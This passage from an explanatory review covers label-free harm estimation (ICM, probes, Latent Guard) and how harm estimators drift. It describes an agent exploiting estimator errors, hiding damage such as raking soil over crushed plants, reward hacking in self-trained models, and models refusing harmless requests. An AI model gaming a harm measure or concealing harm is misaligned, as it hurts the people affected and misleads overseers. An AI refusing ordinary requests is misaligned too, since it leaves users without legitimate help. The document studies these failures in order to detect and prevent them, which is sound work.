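ICM did slightly better than human labels here, getting about 23 more of the 933 test comparisons right. Each human training label came from one person, so the labels were noisy, and the result doesn't show that ICM would beat carefully collected ones. The task also combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so we can't tell how accurate either method is on harm alone.

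Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a larger scale. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

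This is the strongest evidence here that label-free judgements can replace human ones in practice, but the scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than from people. When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models directly, the one trained with ICM was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, but more accurate than one trained on only 512. ICM may therefore be most useful when good human labels are scarce.

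ICM can also fail completely. Without the contradiction rule, it almost always collapsed, giving every Alpaca comparison the same label. Wen and colleagues also designed a task to be impossible for it. They supposed that someone preferred poems containing the word "sun", but told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than chance because nothing in pretraining linked good poems with the sun. A robot that relied on ICM would have the same difficulty recognising that a gardener was attached to a patch of nettles.

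### Harder tests in 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods in less favourable conditions. One of them is similar to ICM but needs less compute, and repeatedly uses a model's own answers as examples for the next round. Earlier work had found its labels to be about as accurate as ICM's. The paper did not test ICM itself.

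Two of the tests involved harm. The first used prompts about whether online comments had a particular feature, such as toxicity or sexual explicitness. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, nearly every method produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. Toxicity was apparently more prominent in the model, so the methods found it whichever feature the prompt was about. A search for one kind of harm could likewise find another instead.

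The second test involved sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Real examples are mostly harmless, so Canavan and colleagues used training sets in which 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one; random guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from these sequences exceeded 0.75.

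A probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, labelled true or false, reached 0.87 on harm with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests another way to avoid harm labels, which is to train a probe on labels for something easy and hope that it carries over to harm, but this was not reliable either.

Another test mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. The methods were roughly as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. Many questions about harm also depend on values, for example whether clearing a wild garden damages or improves it, so a confident answer may be weak evidence that people agree.

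Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can go unnoticed. A designer without labels for the real task cannot check the method's accuracy on it, and good results on standard benchmarks may not carry over to that task.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

An assistant's behaviour can be a poor guide to the harm judgements it represents. It may refuse a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill the lights in a room, and comply with a harmful one. An estimator trained on refusals could therefore learn which requests sound forbidden instead of which are harmful.

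Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded activations in three open assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and again after the fixed markers that follow it. At the first position, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the second, they mostly grouped by whether the model refused.

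Zhao and colleagues then calculated a *harmfulness direction*, the average activation at the first position for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They calculated a refusal direction in the same way from activations at the second position for refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

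To separate recognising harm from refusing, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so recognising harm required a word that sounds like agreement. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No". This is better evidence than the grouping of activations because it shows that changing the representation changes the model's judgement about harm.

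They also built a detector, Latent Guard, which compares a new request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Across five kinds of test on three models, it was more accurate than Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, in 11 of 15 cases and less accurate in three. Its largest advantage was on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals. For Qwen2, it detected 75 per cent of these, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3.

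Further training on up to 400 examples of compliance made the models accept harmful requests, but barely changed how harmful those requests appeared in the activations. A harm estimate based on these activations could therefore remain useful after a model's behaviour has deteriorated. However, this training did not reward the models for lowering the estimate, whereas training against a harm penalty would.

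Latent Guard needs only 200 labels, which help to locate a distinction that the model has already learned. The cost model in Safe RLHF, by contrast, has to learn from annotators what counts as harmful.

### Using a representation of welfare as a training signal

Harm is defined in terms of a particular person's welfare, which is different from the harmfulness of a request. A more ambitious idea, raised in online discussions of AI alignment, is to find the parts of a model that represent other people's values or welfare, extract them, and use them directly as a training signal for the next agent. A related suggestion is to copy the brain's mechanisms for empathy, which infer what someone else is feeling from cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice.

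If an extracted component worked, the robot could apply it to the predicted results of crossing the bed and of going round it. The difference in the gardener's represented welfare would be a harm estimate with a built-in default action. Unlike Bussmann and colleagues' golden-rule method, this approach would not assume that the gardener wants the same things as the robot.

The first difficulty is finding the right component. A designer could compare situations in which the gardener is known to be better or worse off, as Zhao and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests. These comparisons would be labels, though a few hundred might be enough. A search without labels might find something related but different, such as how cheerful a text sounds or how well off a typical reader would expect the gardener to be. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem with Alice.

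The component would also depend on the model it came from, because it takes that model's activations as inputs. An agent with a different network would have to run the original model alongside its own or learn a translation between the two. If the component supplied a reward, training could lead the agent to exploit the component's errors, as happens with other learned rewards. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, since a single direction affected the models' judgements of harm. But the researchers did not test whether a model represents each person's welfare separately, or whether such a representation would work as a reward.

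### Whether pretraining text counts as labels

All of these methods start from a pretrained model. They differ in what else people have to provide about harm:

| Method | What people provide about harm |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | A safety mark for each response and a ranking for each pair |
| Constitutional AI | About ten principles, a few worked examples and prompts that invite harm |
| Latent Guard | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests |
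| ICM | A task description that includes the word "harmless", and a rule against contradictions |
| CCS, if applied to harm | Questions about harm, and which side of the probe means "yes" |

The last two need very little only because pretraining has already provided a great deal. News reports, court judgments, product warnings, complaints and novels all contain human judgements about what is harmful. If someone swapped the words "harmful" and "harmless" everywhere in the pretraining text, ICM would select the fully reversed labels in the example with four claims, and they would be just as coherent as the original ones. The labels are correct because of how people used these words in the text.

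*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It treats ICM and related methods as ways of finding behaviour that is jointly likely according to the pretrained model. This step uses no labels, but the paper describes the whole training process as semi-supervised.

It is therefore more accurate to call these methods free of *new* labels. That is still a saving, since Dai and colleagues describe the cost of human feedback as substantial. But a designer can choose annotators, give them guidelines and check their work, whereas the people who wrote the pretraining text had no common standard, and some wrote far more than others. Their judgements are likely to be most useful for harms many people have written about, such as theft or injury, and least useful for harms that depend on one person's circumstances.

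The results also don't show that an agent could learn about harm without such text. A robot trained from scratch on its own observations, as in the ESAI experiments, has no record of how people use the word "harmless".

Researchers also use labels to evaluate a method. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to choose the sign of each probe, and Wen and colleagues measured ICM's accuracy against the views of four annotators. Researchers needed these labels to find that CCS scored only 53.0 per cent on Alpaca.

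### Judging a description and predicting an effect

Most of these experiments test whether a model can recognise harm in a text. To avoid causing harm, an agent must instead predict what its action will do. For example, a language model can easily recognise that "the robot crushed the gardener's seedlings" describes harm, but the robot has to determine whether there are any seedlings in the bed before it moves.

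A robot could combine the two abilities by using a world model to describe the likely result of each action and a language model to judge how bad each result would be for the gardener. The weaker part would limit the combination. Even if the language model judged perfectly, a robot whose world model couldn't tell whether the bed was planted would do no better than the one that couldn't see the bed.

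The judge would also have to estimate how much harm is done. A probability of 0.9 that crossing harms the gardener could mean a 0.9 chance of bending one stem or of ruining a whole season's work. The costs in Safe RLHF are closer to an amount, but their scale depends on how consistently annotators rank one response above another, which need not match how much anyone loses.

The annotators in Safe RLHF also did not see what happened after a response. They judged whether the response posed a risk, without considering what the user would have done without it. A response that repeats dangerous instructions from the first page of search results may deserve to be marked unsafe but make little difference to what the user does. A refusal to explain the symptoms of a stroke could be marked safe, although an answer might have left the user much better off. These labels are factual in Richens and colleagues'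 sense, because the annotators scored what the assistant wrote rather than how it changed the outcome.

The gap is narrower for agents that act by writing text, such as the computer commands that Canavan and colleagues tested, because the judge can examine the action itself before the agent carries it out. But the text of a command may not show how harmful it would be. Deleting a folder is harmless if the folder holds temporary copies and very harmful if it holds someone's only photographs, and the command looks the same in both cases. The agent has to look inside the folder to tell them apart.

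## How harm estimates drift, and how drift can be detected

Drift is a growing gap between a harm estimate and the harm it was meant to track. An estimate that is accurate when a designer tests it can be misleading a few months later, for several reasons. The estimator may have learned to detect something that only accompanied harm in its training data. Training may push the policy towards actions the estimator misjudges, or into situations it has never encountered. The agent may change the evidence of harm, and the estimate may undercount harm to people who differ from those in the training data.

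### Learning a correlate of harm

Suppose every planted bed in the training data has a wooden border and no empty bed does. An estimator that detects borders makes the same predictions as one that detects plants, so no test in similar gardens can tell them apart. In a garden without borders, the border detector would predict zero harm for every crossing. In a related failure called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

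This can happen without the policy exploiting anything. The estimator stays the same, but borders no longer indicate harm. The clearest evidence comes from the language-model experiments in the previous section. Farquhar and colleagues' probes learned Alice's opinion, and several of Canavan and colleagues' methods picked up toxicity when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Those methods only judged text, so the results don't show how often an acting agent's harm estimate would fail in the same way.

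### Selecting the estimator's mistakes

Suppose a camera-based estimator mistakes a planted bed for an empty one in 5 per cent of views. The robot can look at the bed from 20 positions before choosing its route, and it crosses if the bed looks empty from any of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one view is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, so the robot crosses the planted bed 64 per cent of the time.

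| Views available | Chance that a planted bed looks empty in at least one | Average harm per planted bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.6 |
| 60 | 95% | 3.8 |

The estimated harm is zero in every row because the robot only crosses when the bed looks empty to the estimator. The estimator correctly classifies 95 per cent of views of planted beds, but the robot crosses a planted bed only when the estimator mistakes it for an empty one.

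With a penalty weight of 1, crossing a planted bed is worth 1 if the estimator detects the plants and 5 if it doesn't, while going round is worth 3. A policy-gradient update therefore makes the robot more likely to approach from angles that hide the plants from the camera, even if the robot doesn't understand that the harm estimate is wrong. This is *overoptimisation*, in which training against an imperfect measure keeps improving the measured score after the true result has started to get worse.

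The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If one shadow hid the plants from every position, 20 views would be no more dangerous than one. Real errors are usually partly correlated.

### Low average error and high regret

A more accurate estimator doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because accuracy on the training data is an average. Suppose the robot has three options at a planted bed:

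| Action | Reward minus true harm | Reward minus estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Go round | 3 | 3 |
| Cross in full view | 1 | 1 |
| Cross at an angle that hides the plants | 1 | 5 |

If the hidden crossing makes up one in a thousand training examples, the average error is 0.004. But a policy that maximises the last column always chooses the hidden crossing, which is as bad as any other option. If the hidden crossing made up one in a million examples, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the policy would still choose it.

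The central claim of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, is that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst possible results. On this scale, the robot's regret is 100 per cent. A limit on the largest error would be more useful than a low average error. If the estimate were never wrong by more than ε for any action, the robot's choice could be at most 2ε worse than the best one at a penalty weight of 1.

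High regret does not by itself mean that anyone is worse off than before. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare performance with two other values. The *baseline value*, $V^{\varnothing}$, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. They call performance V η-catastrophic if

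$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

where η runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a garden is worth 100 to the gardener without the robot and would be worth 0 as a random arrangement of soil and plants. A robot that destroys one bed worth 4 leaves 96, which is catastrophic only to degree 0.04. If it repeated the mistake until only 20 remained, the degree would be 0.8. So the importance of an estimator's blind spot depends on how often the policy can exploit it, as well as on the harm it hides each time.

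### When to stop optimising

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how a policy's true reward changes as training optimises an imperfect substitute, or *proxy*. They tested gridworlds, randomly generated environments and decision trees, with proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. The pattern is therefore fairly common in simple environments, but the rewards were random, so this figure doesn't predict how often harm estimates would fail.

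Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the robot makes two kinds of trip equally often. On the first kind, it can take a fast, harmless path that adds 4 to both the true and the estimated total. On the second, it can cross a planted bed at the hidden angle, which adds 2 to the estimated total but subtracts 2 from the true one. At first the robot takes each option half the time it is available, and training then changes its behaviour in whichever direction raises the estimated total fastest.

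| Stage | Uses the fast path | Uses the hidden crossing | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| Fast path reaches its limit | 100% | 75% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 6 | 2 |

At first, the robot takes the fast path more often and also crosses more planted beds, and the benefit of the fast path outweighs the extra harm. Once the robot always takes the fast path, it can raise the estimated total only by crossing more beds, and the true total falls from then on.

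Karwowski and colleagues use this to work out when to stop training. They represent the two reward functions as directions and measure the angle between them, so a larger angle means a less accurate proxy. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{increase in proxy reward}}{\text{distance the policy moves}} < \sin\theta \times \text{length of the proxy reward vector}$$

Here the angle is 53 degrees and its sine is 0.8. When the fast path reaches its limit, the left side falls to 45 per cent of its initial value, so the rule stops training at the best point in the table. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 34 per cent, continue training and lose 0.5 of the true total.

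With a correct bound, the rule prevented the decline in every experiment. But it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the bound might fall. Finding θ is a larger difficulty for label-free training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, which for a harm estimate would be harm labels.

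### Measurements in language models

Researchers can measure overoptimisation by letting a large *gold* reward model stand in for human judgement. They use its judgements to train a proxy, optimise a policy against the proxy, and then see how the gold model scores the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, found that the gold score followed a predictable curve. For reinforcement learning it is

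$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original policies, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e\,d^*$. Under this formula, a policy therefore loses its entire gain at about 2.7 times the best distance, or 7.4 times the best divergence.

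Larger policies gained less from this training but overoptimised by similar amounts. Penalising divergence from the original policy did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. Karwowski and colleagues note that larger reward models and more data made the decline gentler.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which adjust a policy using preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted these algorithms' results well, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

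In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate performance to both the amount of preference data and the distance the policy moves. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Such laws could help a designer plan how many labels to collect, but fitting them requires a gold standard.

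*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows why strong optimisation is so sensitive to errors. When training penalises distance from a reference policy, the influence of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The best policy under such a penalty makes each action's probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/k}$$

where r is the proxy reward and k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference robot uses the hidden crossing 1 per cent of the time and otherwise goes round. The estimated advantage of the crossing is 2. At k = 2, the trained robot uses it on 2.7 per cent of trips. This rises to 36 per cent at k = 0.5 and more than 99 per cent at k = 0.2, although the estimator's error is the same throughout.

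### Reaching unfamiliar situations

A change in behaviour can also make the estimator less reliable even when the policy gains nothing from its errors. Suppose a robot learns to deliver at night because the paths are less crowded. If the estimator's training images all show gardens in daylight, its harm estimates at night could be too high or too low.

If the harm estimate for crossing the bed is too high, the robot avoids the bed and the error persists, as with ESAI's forecasts for untried actions. If the estimate is too low, the robot keeps crossing. Those crossings could correct the error, but only if the estimator keeps learning from a signal that reflects the damage.

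*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* found that a learned reward could fail to train a new policy from scratch, in both small tabular environments and continuous control tasks. Testing the reward only on the policy that trained alongside it can miss this failure, according to the paper. The severity depended on the reward model's design and on which trajectories it had learned from. A designer could therefore freeze the harm estimator, use it to train several new robots from different starting points, and measure how much harm they cause. That measurement would still require some independent information about harm.

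### Changing the evidence of harm

An agent can lower the estimate by altering what the estimator observes. Suppose the robot estimates harm from a photograph taken after each crossing. If raking soil over crushed plants reduces its reward by 0.5, crossing and raking gives a reward of 4.5, compared with 3 for going round. Even if the estimator correctly judged what each photograph shows, training would still favour hiding the damage. A person labelling the same photographs would have the same problem.

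Harm estimates that depend on people's expectations have another weakness. Suppose the robot measures the gardener's loss against a running average of her recent well-being, and each delivery shifts the average a tenth of the way towards the latest value. Starting from an average of 0, if the robot crosses a planted bed every day and leaves her at −4 each time, the measured loss after n previous crossings is

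$$4 \times 0.9^n$$

After seven crossings, the harm estimate is 1.9, less than the 2 that the robot gains by crossing, so a penalty weight of 1 no longer deters the robot. After 20 crossings, the estimate is 0.5. It falls because the average has adjusted to the damage, even though the gardener is just as badly off as she was after the first crossing.

Marklund and colleagues' baseline avoids this problem because it describes what would have happened without any agent, so the agent can't lower it by getting people used to worse conditions. However, the designer has to estimate this baseline, and the estimate becomes less certain as the period without the agent gets further in the past.

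### Undercounting people who are different

An average error rate can hide much larger errors for particular groups. Suppose 90 per cent of planted beds contain tulips and 10 per cent contain wildflowers. An estimator that misses 1 per cent of the tulip beds and 41 per cent of the wildflower beds has an overall miss rate of 5 per cent. If the robot then learns to cross where estimated harm is low, most of the damage falls on people who grow wildflowers.

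ESAI's similarity weighting could introduce a bias of this kind among agents. Each agent has a learned identity vector $\phi_i$, and the strength of the connection between two agents is

$$\beta_{ij} = \max\big(0, \cos(\phi_i,\phi_j)\big)$$

Two vectors have a weight of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles or point in opposite directions. If one robot has learned that low ground cover is easy to damage, its embedding can influence similar robots but not sufficiently different ones. The weights affect how embeddings spread but do not directly multiply the victims' losses, so any undercounting of harm would be indirect.

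Rathva and colleagues penalise strong connections between similar agents to limit in-group favouritism. If the connection strengths are the similarity weights, as in their training loop, each pair contributes $\beta_{ij}^4$ to the penalty. A pair with a weight of 0.9 contributes 0.66, and a pair with a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.008. The penalty therefore weakens strong connections within a group. But it does not push two agents with opposing identities to connect, because their weight and its slope are both zero. On its own, the penalty would be smallest if no agents were connected.

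Rathva and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate the identity vectors to create favouritism, and recommend monitoring whether cooperation depends on similarity. This is a sensible check, but it should include people who have no identity vector. Otherwise, it could miss a group of robots that treat one another equally well but all ignore the gardener.

### Learning from one's own answers

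In label-free training, the target can also change as the model changes. The clearest evidence comes from language models whose reward depends on agreement among their own answers. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, treats the most common answer as correct, and learns to give it more often. These experiments use mathematics and science problems instead of harm judgments, which makes it easy to see when the reward stops favoring correct answers.

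In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared this method with training on correct answers, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 32 solutions per problem. On two of three training sets, the model trained without labels did about as well on new problems as the one trained on correct answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, its performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. After the collapse, the model trained without labels wrote mostly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned a high reward because its solutions agreed with one another.

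*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training pushes the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how this happens. If the majority answer has probability p, fully optimising for the current vote would change this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/k}}{p\,e^{1/k} + 1 - p}$$

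where k is again the penalty on changing the policy. At k = 1, an initial probability of 60 per cent would rise to 80, 92 and then 97 per cent over three rounds. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Correctness doesn't appear in the formula. If a model said that crossing a planted bed was harmless in 60 per cent of its answers, this training would make it increasingly certain.

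He et al. trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial preference without changing whether its answer was correct. They then compared five self-generated rewards on a larger set of problems. Training deteriorated gradually with majority voting and with one measure of confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, majority-vote training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

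*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting helped only models already specialised in mathematics, and that rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting. Training on labelled answers still worked in some cases when a moderate number of the labels were wrong. A fixed set of slightly inaccurate labels may therefore be safer than a target that changes with the model's mistakes.

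The number of training problems also affects drift. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) tries to explain why He and colleagues found stable training with up to 128 problems but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. With N problems, a parameter that affects only one of them gets 1/N of the training signal, while a parameter that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number, gets a signal from all of them. With more problems, each answer takes longer to settle, so a shared bias has more time to grow.

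In Ding's simplified model with two possible answers and three samples per problem, collapse occurs above roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{g^2\,\ln(F^*/F)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where g is the strength of the shared influence, p is the initial probability of the preferred answer, F is the average push towards that answer, and F* = 0.096 is its largest value. If p is 62 per cent, the critical number is about 500 for g = 0.1 and 125 for g = 0.2. If p starts above 79 per cent on every problem, the model predicts no collapse at all.

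Experiments with a small neural network supported the mechanism. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. But predictions based on the network's initial state were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse, so the theory is not yet a reliable way to predict it. The theory does suggest that if a harm judge is trained on its own majority votes, a slight general tendency to answer "harmless" could spread across thousands of cases, including ones the judge originally got right.

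Safeguards can slow this process. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that also require agreement across related questions, use a slowly updated teacher, or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so agreement does not guarantee that those answers are correct.

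### Which problems labels share

Explicit labels prevent some kinds of drift but not others:

| Cause of drift | Can it happen with explicit labels? |
|---|---|
| The estimator learned a correlate of harm | Yes, if the labelled examples don't separate the two |
| The policy selects the estimator's errors | Yes, when a model learns to predict the labels |
| The policy reaches unfamiliar situations | Yes, until someone labels the new situations |
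| The agent hides the damage | Yes, if labellers see only the altered evidence |
| People's expectations fall | Yes, if labellers compare harm with recent conditions |
| The estimate undercounts some groups | Yes, if the labels do |
| The model's own answers become its target | No, if the labels stay fixed |

A harm function that reads a simulator's true state has no prediction errors, but the policy can exploit any harms the function omits, much as it would exploit prediction errors.

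The last row applies only to methods in which the agent generates its own target, such as majority voting or an ESAI embedding trained only to agree with its own forecasts. It does not apply to a method that learns from other agents' rewards, because those rewards don't change to match the agent's predictions.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared labelled and label-free models that score each step of a solution. Policies learned to exploit both, but in different ways. With the label-free scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model began writing a single coherent reasoning step and then stopping. The paper attributes the different failures mainly to patterns in the labelled data rather than to the training procedure. So a designer can't assume that labels will make a scorer harder to exploit.

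### Audit labels

A designer who trains without harm labels can still use a few to check the result. These *audit labels* must stay out of training, and the policy must not be rewarded for doing well on them. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small validation set with correct answers could be used to identify when to stop training, before the model's performance collapsed.

Suppose an inspector draws 300 harmful cases at random and the estimator detects all of them. If its true miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspector can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. If the estimator missed one of the 300, the upper limit would be about 1.6 per cent.

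All 300 cases have to be harmful. If only one crossing in a thousand causes harm, the inspector would need to examine about 300,000 random crossings to find 300 harmful ones. The limit also applies only to the average miss rate. If 10 per cent of the cases involve wildflowers, the sample contains about 30 of them, and detecting all 30 shows only that the miss rate for wildflowers is below about 10 per cent.

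An audit becomes less reliable when its sample is reused. If a designer tests 20 estimators that each miss 1 per cent of harmful cases, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one detects all 300 harmful cases in the sample is 63 per cent. Choosing that estimator and reporting its perfect score would be the same mistake as letting the robot choose among 20 camera views. The designer should check the chosen estimator on a new sample.

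The bound also no longer holds once the policy changes. An estimator with a miss rate of 1 per cent per view would pass the audit about 5 per cent of the time, but a robot that could search 20 independent views would find a misleading one for 18 per cent of planted beds. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a similar limitation in the more general case of a designer checking a system against a random sample of requirements. The guarantees apply only to the distribution the requirements are drawn from, so choosing one that covers the relevant behaviour is an important part of the problem.

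After training, an inspector should check a sample of the new policy's actions. Suppose half of all beds are planted, empty beds always look empty, and the estimator misses plants in 5 per cent of views. If the robot crosses whenever at least one of 20 views of a bed looks empty, 39 per cent of the beds it crosses are planted. An inspector who examined ten of these beds would have a 99 per cent chance of finding damaged plants. An audit using randomly chosen views of planted beds would still measure a miss rate of 5 per cent.

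### Changing harm and appearance separately

A designer can check whether a robot's harm estimate is tracking appearance instead of harm by changing the two independently. Artificial flowers make an empty bed look planted, though the gardener has nothing to lose there. The designer can also sow seeds, which the gardener could lose even though the bed still looks empty. This second test is fair only if the robot has other evidence of the seeds, such as the gardener's planting calendar.

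| Bed | True harm of crossing | Estimator that responds to visible flowers | Estimator that tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, with artificial flowers | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Newly sown, surface looks empty | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Real flowers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary sample might contain only the first and last rows, where both estimators are correct. The middle rows provide two tests that distinguish the estimators. These tests also use harm labels, because the designer must know how each change affects the gardener, but the designer can learn more from a few well-chosen cases than from hundreds of ordinary ones. The tests can only rule out correlates that the designer thinks to test.

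A similar experiment could test whether ESAI's embedding tracked reward instead of harm in Moral Temptation. The researchers could set the reward for both STEAL and HELP to 3 while leaving their effects on others unchanged. If the difference between the embeddings disappeared, the embedding was probably tracking reward.

Rathva and colleagues propose a different test, in which researchers change the embedding directly and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. This would show whether the embedding influences decisions, but not whether it measures harm, because an embedding that tracked tyre wear could influence decisions just as strongly.

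### Disagreement between estimators

A designer can detect drift without new labels by training several estimators from different starting points, on different data or with different signals, and examining cases where their predictions disagree. If half of all probes followed Alice's mistaken opinion, as almost half did in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a group of five with different starting points would include at least one probe that followed it and one that did not 94 per cent of the time.

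Combining estimators can also make errors harder to exploit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a theoretical justification for using several reward models in this way. Suppose three camera-based estimators each miss a planted bed in 5 per cent of views, and the robot uses the highest of their three harm estimates. If their errors are independent, all three fail on one view in 8,000, and the chance of finding such a view among 20 is 0.25 per cent.

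But estimators often share training data, sensors and assumptions. If low sunlight misleads all three in 1 per cent of views, the chance of finding a misleading view among 20 is at least 18 per cent, and the estimators will agree in the very cases the robot is most likely to exploit. Estimators that use different evidence, such as a camera, a planting calendar and the gardener's later behaviour, are less likely to fail together. A reading of the agent's internal states could provide another comparison, although training against it can make it unreliable.

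Disagreement also shows where audit labels would be most useful. An inspector could check every crossing on which the estimators differ and a random sample of those on which they agree. The random sample is needed to find mistakes that all the estimators share.
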